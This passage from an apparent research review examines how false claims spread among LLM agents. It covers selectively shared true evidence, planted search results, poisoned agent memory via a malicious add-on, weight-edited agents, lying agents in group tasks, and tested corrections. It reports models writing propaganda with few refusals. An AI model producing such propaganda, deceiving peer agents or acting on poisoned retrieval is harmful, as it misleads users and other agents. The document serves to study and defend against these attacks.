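*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimated *R* for false claims among AI agents. Six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 questions from the public collections TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and read one another's answers over five rounds. Jamshidi ran each set-up 100 times. Under attack, *R* was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring, 1.13 when they were all connected and 1.21 in a network with hubs. With one corrupted agent, *R* was 1.04, just above the level at which spread sustains itself. Unexpectedly, it was lower, at 0.81, with two corrupted agents making matching false claims.

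Jamshidi calculated these figures with a formula instead of counting which agents took a claim from which others. The formula gives each pair of agents a probability of adoption, based on the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the two agents and their places in the network. *R* is the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of agents. If every pair has a probability of 0.2, *R* is 5 × 0.2 = 1 for six fully connected agents and 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 for twelve. The reported *R* rose from 0.89 for three agents to 1.31 for twelve, but some of this rise may come from the way *R* is calculated.

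The results are also inconsistent. Jamshidi reports an *R* of 0.34 for an agent working alone, although it has no other agents to infect. For groups that were not under attack, the study gives an *R* of 0.34 in one place and 0.04 in another.

With one corrupted agent out of six, false claims rose from 8.2 per cent of all claims in the first round to 14.6 per cent in the fifth. An agent that made only false claims could produce about 17 per cent on its own, so the agents' answers do not show a takeover. The comparison between networks is more believable than the values of *R*, since a ring would plausibly limit the spread of false claims better than a network with hubs. But the study doesn't establish that false claims among AI agents have passed a tipping point.

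### From names to facts

The naming game leaves out much of what matters in a dispute about facts. Either name is as good as the other, so an agent has little reason to resist a change, and it earns points for agreeing. An agent that knows where a painter was born does have a reason to resist, and usually nobody rewards it for agreeing. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) stresses that the experimenter supplied the game's incentive to agree. The game shows that language models can sustain a convention when they are rewarded for matching, but not which conventions they would form for reasons of their own.

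Prior knowledge should therefore raise the threshold. In Ashery and colleagues' Llama 3 groups, even a preference that did not show up when agents chose with an empty memory raised the number of committed agents needed from one to six. A well-established fact might raise the threshold much more, and the defaults that Probine and colleagues found on political topics might raise it too.

However, unlike committed agents in the naming game, which can only repeat a name, a propaganda source can argue. With every model Bin Tareaf tested, a 10 per cent minority failed to overturn the convention in most runs, whereas one source among ten misled many of the agents in Huang and colleagues' groups. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is measured in whole groups and the second in individual agents, but argument may offset some of the resistance that knowledge provides.

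It is also unclear whether factual claims have a sharp threshold. Tripling the number of sources in those groups raised the rate of false private answers by only about a third, which doesn't look like a tipping point. But these rates are averages over many questions and several models. If each question tipped at a different number of sources, the average would still rise smoothly. To find out, researchers would have to add sources one at a time while keeping the question and the model fixed.

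The naming-game results probably apply best to choices of wording. "Estate tax" and "death tax" both name the same levy, for instance, but the choice between them can favour one side of a political argument. A persistent minority could change which term a group of models uses without contradicting any facts the models have learned.

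## Propaganda made of true evidence

A propaganda source can mislead a network by passing on some true results and leaving out others, without stating anything false. The US tobacco industry did this in the 1950s. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, recount that in December 1953 the heads of six tobacco companies agreed to counter the science on smoking with other science. In 1954 the committee they founded sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable studies and questioned the others.

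It is hard to tell from history how much this propaganda achieved, since smoking was already popular and the tobacco companies also gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a simulation in which they could add or remove the propagandist without changing anything else.

### Scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

The simulation is an epistemic network model, in which inquirers gather evidence, share it with their neighbours and update their beliefs. There are two treatments. Everyone knows that A works half of the time. B works slightly more often, but for all the scientists know it might work slightly less often. Each scientist starts with a random credence, which is the probability it gives to B being better. Each round then has four steps:

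1. Scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times and count the successes. The others use A, which teaches them nothing new.
2. Scientists share their results with their neighbours and update by Bayes' rule.
3. Policymakers, who run no trials and start with credences below 0.5, update on the results of the scientists they listen to.
4. The propagandist, who can see every scientist's results, sends all the policymakers extra results that favour A.

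Suppose B works 60 per cent of the time if it is better and 40 per cent if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The final odds therefore depend only on the starting odds and the surplus of successes over failures. A study with six successes in ten trials has a surplus of two and multiplies the odds by 2.25, which raises a policymaker's credence that B is better from 25 to 43 per cent. A study with four successes in ten lowers it from 25 to 13 per cent.

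### Sharing other people's results

In selective sharing, the propagandist runs no studies and passes on only the scientists' results in which B worked less than half the time. When B's true success rate is 60 per cent, about 17 per cent of ten-trial studies have fewer than five successes, so ten scientists produce one or two such studies per round.

The effect on a policymaker depends on how many scientists they also hear from directly. A scientist's average study has a surplus of two successes. The misleading studies have an average surplus of 2.8 failures but are much rarer, so the propagandist collects an average surplus of only 0.47 failures per scientist per round, or 4.7 from ten scientists. A policymaker who listens to two of the ten gets a surplus of four successes, which is less than 4.7, and drifts toward the wrong treatment. One who listens to three gets six and drifts toward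 the right treatment. In this example, policymakers drift toward the wrong treatment if they listen to fewer than about 24 per cent of the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the same contest as a tug of war. They write a policymaker's average credence *c* after each round as

*c*(*t* + 1) = *Y*<sub>P</sub> × *Y*<sub>S</sub> × *c*(*t*)

where the propagandist's factor *Y*<sub>P</sub> is always below 1 and the scientists' factor *Y*<sub>S</sub> is always above 1. In many of their simulations the propagandist won, and policymakers became nearly certain of the false belief while the scientists agreed on the true one.

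Larger studies help policymakers most. Only about 2 per cent of hundred-trial studies have fewer than fifty successes, so a policymaker who listens to just one scientist in 250 will still drift toward the correct belief. A bigger difference between the treatments has a similar effect. But adding scientists can make matters worse. If a policymaker listens to three scientists and the total number of scientists grows from ten to twenty, the policymaker still gets six successes per round, but the propagandist now has 9.4 failures to share. A chatbot that reads a few search results is in a similar position. Additional honest pages it never reads can't help it, but they may give a propagandist more to promote.

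How scientists are connected affects how long they take to agree. Zollman found that sparsely connected scientists are slower but often more accurate, since a run of bad luck is less likely to mislead all of them at once. With a propagandist present, slow agreement helps policymakers only if the scientists influence them more than the propagandist does. When B worked 70 per cent of the time and studies had twenty trials, policymakers did better if the scientists formed a ring. When B worked 55 per cent of the time and studies had five trials, policymakers did better if all the scientists shared results with one another, because the propagandist had less time to mislead them.

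Part of the propagandist's power comes from repetition, since a policymaker may receive the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulations without double counting, the propagandist was weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the results were otherwise similar.

### Running many small studies

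In biased production, the propagandist runs its own studies with the same methods as the scientists and publishes only those that favour A. The table shows the results the propagandist can expect from 1,000 trials of a treatment that works 60 per cent of the time.

| Trials per study | Studies | Misleading studies, on average | Surplus of failures in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
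| 10 | 100 | 17 | 47 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | almost none | almost none |

Scientists who published all of the same 1,000 trials would contribute 200 more successes than failures. If a propagandist ran as many trials as the scientists a policymaker hears from, its evidence would therefore outweigh theirs with single-trial studies but not with ten-trial ones. Few readers would take a study of one patient seriously, so Weatherall and colleagues advise the propagandist to use the smallest studies that readers will accept.

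More scientists always help policymakers against this strategy, because the propagandist can't use their results. Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing works better for the propagandist when there are many scientists and the question is hard. It costs less, and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry research.

Selecting which results to report can slow learning even when nobody wants to mislead. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. If each study has ten trials and the success rate is 60 per cent, such a pair averages about one more success than failure, compared with four more for two studies chosen at random. The policymakers still moved toward the truth, but much more slowly.

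### Choosing the topic or the researcher

A propagandist can also draw attention to a different question. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how Coca-Cola funded and promoted research on exercise, much of it sound, which shifted blame for obesity away from sugary drinks. In the paper's example, a reader believes with probability 0.6 that sugary drinks cause obesity and with probability 0.4 that inactivity does. After learning that obesity has risen, the reader raises the probability for sugary drinks to 0.77. If the reader then becomes certain that inactivity is a cause, that probability falls to 0.63, because there is less left for sugary drinks to explain.

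O'Connor and Freeborn argue that accurate research can still mislead people, because the company chooses which causes to publicise and its audience hears too much about inactivity and too little about drinks. This answers the objection that accurate research should make beliefs more accurate. But if inactivity really is a cause, 0.63 is the right figure given what the reader knows. The reader therefore responded correctly to the research on exercise, and the fault lies in the missing evidence about drinks.

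A company can shape the evidence even earlier by choosing whom to fund. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). The model is based on a real case, summarised by Weatherall and colleagues, involving a class of heart drugs. Studies that measured irregular heartbeats found that the drugs worked well, but studies that counted deaths later found that the drugs killed patients. Industry funded the heartbeat studies, which let the scientists running them publish more. No scientist had to change a method or a conclusion. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the same analysis to the technology industry, where research can shift blame for a product's harms from its design to its users.

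### Why correct reasoning may not help

The argument that rational updating offers no protection has four steps:

1. Evidence on many questions is noisy, so some honest studies point the wrong way.
2. A propagandist who searches enough studies can find these and pass them on unaltered.
3. An audience that treats what it receives as a fair sample gives each of them full weight.
4. If they outweigh the other evidence the audience hears, Bayes' rule moves it toward the false conclusion.

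The third step is the questionable one, because a fully rational audience would also consider how the evidence reached it. Suppose the audience knows that a propagandist searched 100 ten-trial studies and shared every one with fewer than five successes. If B works 60 per cent of the time, about 17 studies should fit that description, and if B works 40 per cent of the time, about 63 should. An audience that receives 17 should therefore conclude that B is almost certainly better, even though every study it read suggests that B is worse.

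To reason like this, the audience has to know that somebody selected the studies and how many there were to choose from. A propagandist can hide both. In a National Academies publication, David Michaels describes how fossil fuel companies funded people who looked like scientists to claim that scientists disagreed about climate change. The selection can also pass through an honest intermediary. If an AI model reads the 17 studies and sincerely reports that B seems worse, a second model has no reason to distrust the first one's motives and may never see the studies. (State campaigns also use intermediaries to hide where content comes from.)

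An audience that suspects a source but doesn't know how it selects evidence can give that evidence less weight. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) writes this as a mixture, τσ + (1 − τ)ρ, where σ is the process that supposedly produced the evidence, ρ is some other process and τ is the degree of trust. Suppose τ is one half and ρ is the toss of a fair coin. A study with four successes in ten then divides the odds on B by 1.4 instead of 2.25. The discounted study misleads the audience less but still moves it in the wrong direction.

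Discounting can nevertheless work well against sources that misreport their results. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) simulated 64 agents, each connected to all the others. Some reported every success as a failure and every failure as a success. The rest knew what share of agents were unreliable but not which ones. When half were unreliable, groups that believed every report chose the right answer in 40 per cent of the runs that reached agreement. Groups that discounted reports to match the known reliability did so in 98 per cent, though they usually took longer. Ball and colleagues didn't test selective sharing, in which every report is accurate.

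A general discount also does little against a few well-connected sources. In a network of 1,005 people based on real emails, Ball and colleagues made the ten best-connected members report reversed results. The median time for average credence to reach 0.7 rose from 1,250 to 2,000 rounds. Fewer than 1 per cent of members were unreliable, so a discount based on the members' average reliability would have changed almost nothing. Ball and colleagues ran each set-up only ten times, but the result fits other evidence that unyielding sources have more influence when they are central.

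Judging sources by whether they agree with us is risky. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall modelled agents that put less trust in evidence from those with different beliefs, and found that such groups could split permanently even when all the evidence was honest. In a related model from *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), agents who judged sources this way could do worse in the very long run than an agent who listened to nobody. In simulations by the PolyGraphs project (2024), where agents trusted like-minded peers, more trust led to more knowledge.

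Other defences change the evidence that reaches the audience. Weatherall and colleagues recommend funding a few large studies instead of many small ones, or having scientists combine small studies before they publish. O'Connor and Freeborn suggest that a public body distribute industry's research money, so that companies can't choose whom to fund. But they cite Holman and Bruner's warning that central funding can make the bias worse if it rewards researchers whom industry has already made productive. They also suggest requiring companies to add context. For example, Coca-Cola could publicise research on exercise only alongside research on soda and diabetes.

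### True fragments and AI agents

AI agents can discount a source if somebody tells them to. In *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), an agent told to trust a source accepted a falsehood and took about 900 futile actions over a week, while an agent told to distrust the source took none. But the experimenters supplied that warning, which a propagandist would not do.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, tested whether selected true statements can mislead agents that have no such label. They used tweets about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. For each false or unverified rumour, a team of attacking agents chose and arranged material from accurate tweets to suggest that the rumour was true, then posted it from several accounts. Five analyst agents read these posts among ordinary ones and reported what they believed had happened.

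The analysts built on eight proprietary models adopted the false conclusion in 74.4 per cent of cases on average, and those built on six open models did so in 70.6 per cent. The rates ranged from 42.4 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. The main results include no comparison with analysts who read an unselected sample of the same tweets, so the attack may not have caused all of these errors. The closest comparison is with a single agent that did all the attacking team's work, which succeeded 26.8 per cent of the time, against 77.0 per cent for the full team. This gap suggests that careful selection and arrangement made a large difference.

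The posts may not have been entirely true. The attacking agents could reword the tweets in vaguer terms, and one of those same agents checked that the result was still accurate. A vague version of a true statement can imply something false, as when the bridge's two damaged piers were described as "cracks in the bridge".

Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but this may apply only to small models that have learned to build chains of causes without learning to check them. Open models trained for reasoning were misled more often than ordinary models of the same size (79.2 against 67.1 per cent at seven billion weights), and asking two models to reason step by step raised their rates by three to five percentage points. However, the more capable proprietary models tended to be harder to mislead.

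The experiment also somewhat supports the worry about honest intermediaries. When a majority vote of analysts or a separate AI judge decided what to accept as fact, false conclusions got through more than 60 per cent of the time. The judge did only slightly better than the vote, even though it could see the original posts. These rates were somewhat lower than the analysts' own error rates, so errors persisted through the extra step but did not become more common.

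### Neutral wording

Selected facts may have another advantage in that they can be presented without persuasive language. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents claims to check and planted misleading passages, written in three styles, among their search results. Neutral passages in the style of a news agency led to wrong verdicts 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for formal passages full of citations and 36.9 per cent for rumours. The researchers suggest that models have learned to distrust text that is obviously meant to persuade.

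Agents gave wrong verdicts 7.9 per cent of the time when their search results were clean and 40.2 per cent of the time when one result in ten was planted. The rate rose to 55.8 per cent with three planted results and 57.9 per cent with five. These figures exclude cases in which the agent declined to answer. Newer models did better but were still vulnerable. With five planted results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 26.3 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 39.1 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 52.4 per cent.

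Agents rejected true claims 14.5 per cent of the time when the wording was hedged ("results suggest") and 6.8 per cent when it was confident. Hedging made little difference to how often they caught false claims. The percentages imply only about fifteen claims per model, so the gap amounts to a handful of answers. If the gap holds up, an honest scientist who reports uncertainty would be at a disadvantage against a propagandist who states a selected result confidently.

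Two simple defences, filtering out unusual text and telling agents to scrutinise their search results, cut the attack's success from 41 per cent to between 14 and 22 per cent. They also cut the share of tasks that agents completed with clean search results from 83 per cent to between 48 and 58 per cent. The formal models have a similar trade-off, because an audience that discounts everything also learns more slowly from honest sources.

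Hu and colleagues' experiment supports the formal models' general claim that selection can mislead an audience without any outright lie. It does not confirm how selection works in Weatherall and colleagues' model, where misleading studies arise by chance and each additional one strengthens the propagandist. Hu and colleagues' agents drew false causal connections between facts, which is closer to industrial distraction, and the attack worked best with 11 to 15 posts and less well with 16 to 20. Zhan and colleagues' results also levelled off after three planted passages, but those passages supported false verdicts with invented evidence, so the results are only weakly relevant to propaganda that uses true evidence.

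Neither experiment tested the formal model's most useful predictions, which are that an audience is protected by large studies and by hearing from a larger share of the honest sources. A direct test would give agents real trial results through a selector, and vary the size of the studies and the number of honest sources while keeping the wording the same.

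## How false claims outlive their source

A campaign can end while its articles stay online, and by then some of the models that read them may have written articles of their own. The claim could then keep spreading with nobody promoting it. The process has four steps:

1. A propaganda source publishes an article that makes a false claim.
2. A benign agent finds the article, accepts the claim and saves it in its memory.
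3. The agent publishes its own article repeating the claim (write-back).
4. Other agents find both articles, treat them as independent evidence and accept the claim too. They then publish articles of their own, and the process repeats.

Yu, Wang and colleagues built a small simulated network in which all four steps could happen (*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, 2026).

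### A wristband that never existed

In one run, six GPT-5.5 agents considered the claim that the electronics company Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in China in 2022. No such product exists. One agent was the propaganda source, and the other five had no instruction to favour or oppose the claim. All six could message their neighbours and search the same simulated web.

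The source first published an article about the Rowan, saying that its features matched those of Xiaomi's other bands. In the first round, one benign agent, agent 4, searched for the claim and found the source's article and two real pages about other Xiaomi bands. It answered that it was uncertain because only one page mentioned the Rowan.

Agents 1 and 5 were less cautious and accepted the claim, and they published articles about it. When agent 4 searched again in the second round, it found their two articles and the source's, and the real pages were no longer in the top three results. Agent 1 had also sent agent 4 a message accepting the claim based on the Rowan article. Agent 4 then accepted the claim because the pages it had found directly reported the release, and it published another article.

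The mistake is counting repeated claims as independent evidence. Suppose agent 4 initially thinks the odds that the Rowan exists are 1 to 20, and a page naming the product is four times as likely to appear if the product is real. One page then raises the probability from 5 to 17 per cent, and three independent pages would raise it to 76 per cent. But if the second and third pages only repeat the first, the probability should stay at 17 per cent.

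Agent 4 could not easily discover this because the search results showed a title and an excerpt but no author or date. Agents writing an article were also instructed to state the claim directly and make it convincing, so agent 4's earlier doubts about the Rowan were unlikely to reach the next reader.

Copies can also look different from the original. In a run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the source invented an OpenAI model called Nano Guava that could run on a phone. A benign agent accepted the claim and wrote its own article, adding a real advantage of models that run on phones, which it had found on a genuine page. A reader who compared the two articles could easily take them for independent accounts.

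A propaganda source that keeps publishing may be able to corroborate its own claims. In a run with Claude Sonnet 5, an agent doubted that Amazon had a drone research division called Project Bindweed, because only one page named it. A round later, the agent found a second page and accepted the claim, describing the two pages as independent sources. The propaganda source published an article every round, so it may have written both.

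### Ten models and 540 invented claims

Yu and colleagues repeated this procedure with 540 invented claims that something fictitious belonged to a larger group. One claim was that the pop group IVE had added a seventh member named Sohwa. They checked that no real record matched the claims, then filled the simulated web with 1,618 real background pages that mentioned none of the invented things.

In the main experiment, one source and five benign agents ran the same model. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched for the claim, read the top three results and its neighbours' latest messages, and chose to accept the claim, reject it or remain uncertain. It also rewrote a private note to carry into the next round. Benign agents published an article whenever they accepted the claim. Neighbours could see an agent's choice, so the results measure public statements rather than private answers.

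The researchers tried a fully connected network, a tree with the source at the top, and a network of two communities with the source inside one of them. The table gives the percentage of benign agents that accepted the claim, averaged over all claims. For the last column, the researchers used Qwen3-8B as the source in a fully connected network and tested a sample of 100 claims.

| Model of the benign agents | Asked directly | Fully connected | Tree | Two communities | Qwen3-8B as source |
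|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 85.1 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 30.6 |
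| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 17.6 |

Models that had seen only the claim accepted it at most 9.1 per cent of the time. After ten rounds, between 33.7 and 96.0 per cent of benign agents accepted it. Larger models were not reliably safer, and among the Qwen models acceptance rose with size up to 32 billion parameters.

The main results mix a model's ability to resist propaganda with its ability to write it, because each model wrote the propaganda that its own copies read. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the propaganda instead, acceptance by Claude Opus 5 fell from 47.2 to 10.0 per cent. Some of the strongest models' apparent weakness may therefore reflect how well they write propaganda. The models seldom refused to write it. Claude Sonnet 5 refused for 13 of the 540 claims, Opus 5 for three, and the other eight models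 for none.

Usually, either all five benign agents accepted a claim or hardly any did. In the fully connected Qwen3-8B groups, all five accepted 81.7 per cent of the claims. For the rest, the acceptance rate among agents was only about 15 per cent. The agents ran the same model and searched with the same words, so together they provided little more than one independent opinion.

Less plausible claims spread less, but not by much. Averaged over three networks, the four Qwen models accepted 97.8 per cent of ordinary claims, such as a band gaining a new member, and 96.0 per cent of unusual but feasible ones. They accepted 83.9 per cent of claims that were far-fetched but coherent, and 82.4 per cent of claims that broke a law of physics, a rule of logic or a similar hard limit. A claim's subject mattered more than its plausibility. The models accepted 98.1 per cent of claims about commerce, where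 new products appear all the time, and 72.4 per cent of claims about mathematics.

One source was usually enough to convince agents, so adding more had a small effect. With five benign Qwen3-8B agents, going from one source to five raised acceptance from 84.4 to 88.5 per cent. Adding benign agents did not help much either, since a single source still convinced 83.4 per cent of agents in a group with nine benign members.

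The shape of the network also made little difference to the final reach, except with Claude Opus 5. The averaging rules give a central source a large advantage, but they assume that influence travels only along the connections between members. Here every agent could find the source's articles through a search, which in effect connected the source to everyone.

Network shape had a clearer effect on timing. Yu and colleagues recorded the last round in which any agent switched to accepting a claim, excluding switches in the first round. For the Qwen models, this averaged 3.73 rounds with two communities and 5.07 in the fully connected network. Averaging rules predict the opposite, that densely connected groups settle sooner. The researchers suggest that the delay occurs because agents with more neighbours hear more conflicting messages. The measure may also exaggerate the delay, because it counts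 only the last switch when an agent accepts a claim, drops it and accepts it again.

### After the source falls silent

Yu and colleagues tested whether claims outlived their source by silencing the source from round 5 onward in groups running Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They left its articles on the web and let the benign agents keep their notes. By round 10, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point for both models at every level of plausibility. With Qwen3-8B, it stayed at 95.5 per cent for the most plausible claims and went from 71.4 to 71.1 per cent for the impossible ones. Acceptance was at most 2.6 points higher when the source remained active.

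There was little reason for acceptance to fall, because the agents faced the same question and could still find the same articles. The source had already published five, more than the three results each agent saw. The experiment therefore shows that silencing a source achieves little if its articles stay up, but not that the benign agents' own articles kept agents accepting the claim. Testing that would also require deleting the source's articles.

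The false claims affected a later task. After the tenth round, the researchers asked each benign agent to recommend three items of the relevant kind, such as wristbands. They did this for the 260 claims where the question made sense. The invented item appeared in 15 to 76 per cent of answers, depending on the model. When it appeared, it was the first recommendation at least three quarters of the time. Letting the agents search again lowered the rates by only a few percentage points, because they could still find the articles.

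### How much write-back adds

Yu and colleagues also took away messages, memory and search in turn, using fully connected groups running Qwen3-8B.

| What the agents could use | Benign agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| Memory | 6.6% |
| Messages | 27.5% |
| Messages and memory | 29.8% |
| Search | 85.0% |
| Search and memory | 86.0% |
| Search and messages | 88.2% |
| All three | 84.4% |

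Search alone had as much effect as all three together, so most of the effect came from articles. Little of it depended on the benign agents' articles. Acceptance of the claim fell only from 84.4 to 83.1 per cent when the researchers stopped benign agents from publishing, and to 80.4 per cent when benign agents could also publish articles that rejected the claim or expressed uncertainty.

In another test, Qwen3-8B read ten search results and answered once, with no other agents involved. It accepted the planted claim 88.1 per cent of the time when one result was planted, and at least 98 per cent of the time when five or more were. For this model, a single planted page produced almost the whole effect, and write-back added very little.

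Write-back could matter more for models that ask for a second source. The GPT-5.5 agent that doubted the Rowan changed its answer after it found other benign agents' articles, and the Claude Sonnet 5 agent explicitly asked for corroboration. The researchers selected these two examples to describe, and they ran the tests without write-back only on Qwen3-8B, which rarely needed a second page. Write-back would also matter if somebody took the original articles down, because the copies would remain.

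### Claims stored in memory

Agents with memory but no messages or search results never saw the source's articles, so they had nothing false to remember except their own guesses. The low figure for memory alone therefore does not mean that memory is harmless.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) had five agents running the same small model chat for three rounds. They had altered one agent's weights so that it gave a false answer to a particular question, such as which sport the baseball player Kenny Lofton played, and tended to support its answers with invented evidence. They did not tell it to mislead the others, and it kept to its false answer less consistently than a propaganda source would. The altered version of Vicuna, one of the three models tested, gave the false answer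 98.6 per cent of the time alone but only 62.7 per cent of the time after the chat.

The researchers then saved the conversations in a searchable store and questioned benign agents that could search them but no longer had the chat in their prompts. Only one of the roughly 1,000 stored conversations was about the altered fact. The table shows how often benign agents gave the false answer on one of the two main question sets.

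| Model | After the chat | Later, using ten stored excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42.3% | 40.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.4% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 50.9% | 50.7% |

The false claim was almost as effective when retrieved from stored conversations as it had been in the live one, even though nobody was still promoting it. The models tested are old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But any agent that retrieves old conversations can retrieve the errors in them, however capable it is.

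Larger groups were harder to mislead in this experiment. Vicuna's rate was 45.8 per cent with one benign agent and 28.8 per cent with nine, but Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between five benign agents and nine. This difference is expected because the agents in this experiment shared a chat, where added agents dilute the source, while those in Yu and colleagues' experiment shared a search.

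The same group later found a setting in which false knowledge hardly spread. In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the coding knowledge of one of three programmers in a team of agents, for example by replacing the fact that Python removes duplicates from a list with "set" with the false claim that it uses "distinct". The team's success rate barely changed. With Qwen 2.5, it was 71.5 per cent without the alteration and between 71.0 and 71.7 per cent with it, depending on the method of alteration. The teams often wrote the program without the disputed function. This protection broke down when there were too many alterations, and it isn't available when the task is to state the disputed fact itself, such as whether a wristband exists.

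An agent's memory can hold opinions as well as facts. In *MEMORY Wins All*, written for a 2027 conference, Seo, Choi and colleagues studied personal assistants that summarise social media for their users and save some of what they read. They first tested ordinary Reddit discussions, 30 in each of four categories. The assistant summarised the comments, saved the summary and later answered a question on the topic. When its memory was empty, 45.0 per cent of its answers leaned toward the opinion the researchers were tracking. This rose to 55.0 per cent when the memory held a summary of all the comments and to 73.3 per cent when it held only comments on one side.

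The rise from 45 to 55 per cent amounts to about 12 answers out of 120, so it is weak evidence that ordinary discussions bias an assistant. The larger rise came from choosing which comments to keep. In the main experiment, an attacker posted biased comments and also persuaded the user to install a malicious add-on that saved those comments to memory. The attack raised the share of answers giving the attacker's preferred opinion from 17.9 to 97.9 per cent on average across six small models, and from 41.8 to 91.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. In a test on one model without the add-on's special treatment, the biased comments were buried among ordinary ones and had little effect. A propagandist who can only post comments is therefore much weaker than one who also influences what the assistant remembers.

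### Bad evidence or bad judgement

Accepting the Rowan as real may have been a reasonable response to misleading evidence. The researchers had kept any mention of the invented products off the simulated web, so no page could contradict the source. Xiaomi does release wristbands, and a person who read an article about a new one would probably believe it. On the real web, a model can face the same situation with a data void, a topic about which little reliable text exists.

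The experiment also contained no true claims, so an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 5 accepted few claims from the weaker source, but we can't tell whether it was better at spotting falsehoods or just more reluctant to believe anything new. Adding real but obscure products, each with a single genuine page, would help distinguish the two.

Still, agents could have answered that they were uncertain. Some did at first, for good reasons, but later mistook repetition for confirmation. Agents also often accepted impossible claims, which suggests poor judgement, although the wording of some claims makes this less clear. One claim was that a 2024 paper had identified the largest prime number and stated that there were none above it. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, but a mistaken paper could easily say that there is, so an agent could accept that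 the paper existed without believing its conclusion.

Other experiments have tested groups that did have evidence against the false claim. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), five agents had to work out where an object was after several moves. Each had seen only some of the moves, but together they had seen enough to locate it. When all five were honest, a majority of the four scored agents chose the right location in 72.5 per cent of runs. When the fifth agent, which had seen the last move, lied about it, the figure fell to 14.2 per cent. In about half of the failures a majority chose the false location, and in the others the group mostly failed to agree. The false report kept spreading through honest agents even after the liar had left.

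The test was hard because the liar withheld important evidence as well as adding a false report. Yan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 with low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-v4-pro with none, so more careful reasoning might have helped. But the result shows that a false claim can survive in a group that holds evidence against it, even without many planted articles online.

Groups of agents can also lose good evidence as they talk. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gave agents running GPT-4.1 different parts of a news article and gave one agent false information instead. A single GPT-4.1 agent that read the whole article identified every falsehood. But after three rounds of discussion, the group retained 19.3 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 46.5 per cent when no agent had false information.

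A model's prior knowledge offers some protection against false claims. Seo and colleagues put notes supporting well-known conspiracy theories, such as those about Adolf Hitler's death, into an assistant's memory. The assistant agreed with the notes 28 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, it agreed 63 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues tested only claims about invented things, so the acceptance rates they found are probably a poor guide to how often models accept falsehoods about famous people and events.

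### What corrections can do

Yu and colleagues tested four remedies on fully connected groups running Qwen3-8B, applying two from the start and two after the source had stopped communicating.

| Remedy | Benign agents that accepted the claim | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently and assess information | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on the original web pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
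| One article refuting the claim, added after round 5 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent after round 5 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The reminder and the labels gave agents no evidence against the claim. An agent that followed the reminder and assessed its search results would still find several articles that supported the claim and none that disputed it. The labelled pages were genuine, but none of them mentioned the invented product, so trusting them more did not help.

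Each refutation was a single article that addressed the claim directly, while the source and the benign agents could have published as many as 30 supporting articles by then. The refutation probably still had an effect because the search ranked pages by how well their words matched the claim, and the refutation restated the claim before disputing it. The results were again nearly all or nothing, perhaps because agents that searched with the same words either all saw the refutation or all missed it.

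The correction appeared in every agent's messages, so it didn't have to compete for a place in the search results. It was presented as a notice from the platform and said that a review had found the claim false. The refutations were less definite because their writer was instructed to argue only that the evidence was inadequate. The correction may have worked better because of its delivery, its apparent authority or its firmer verdict, but the experiment did not test these separately.

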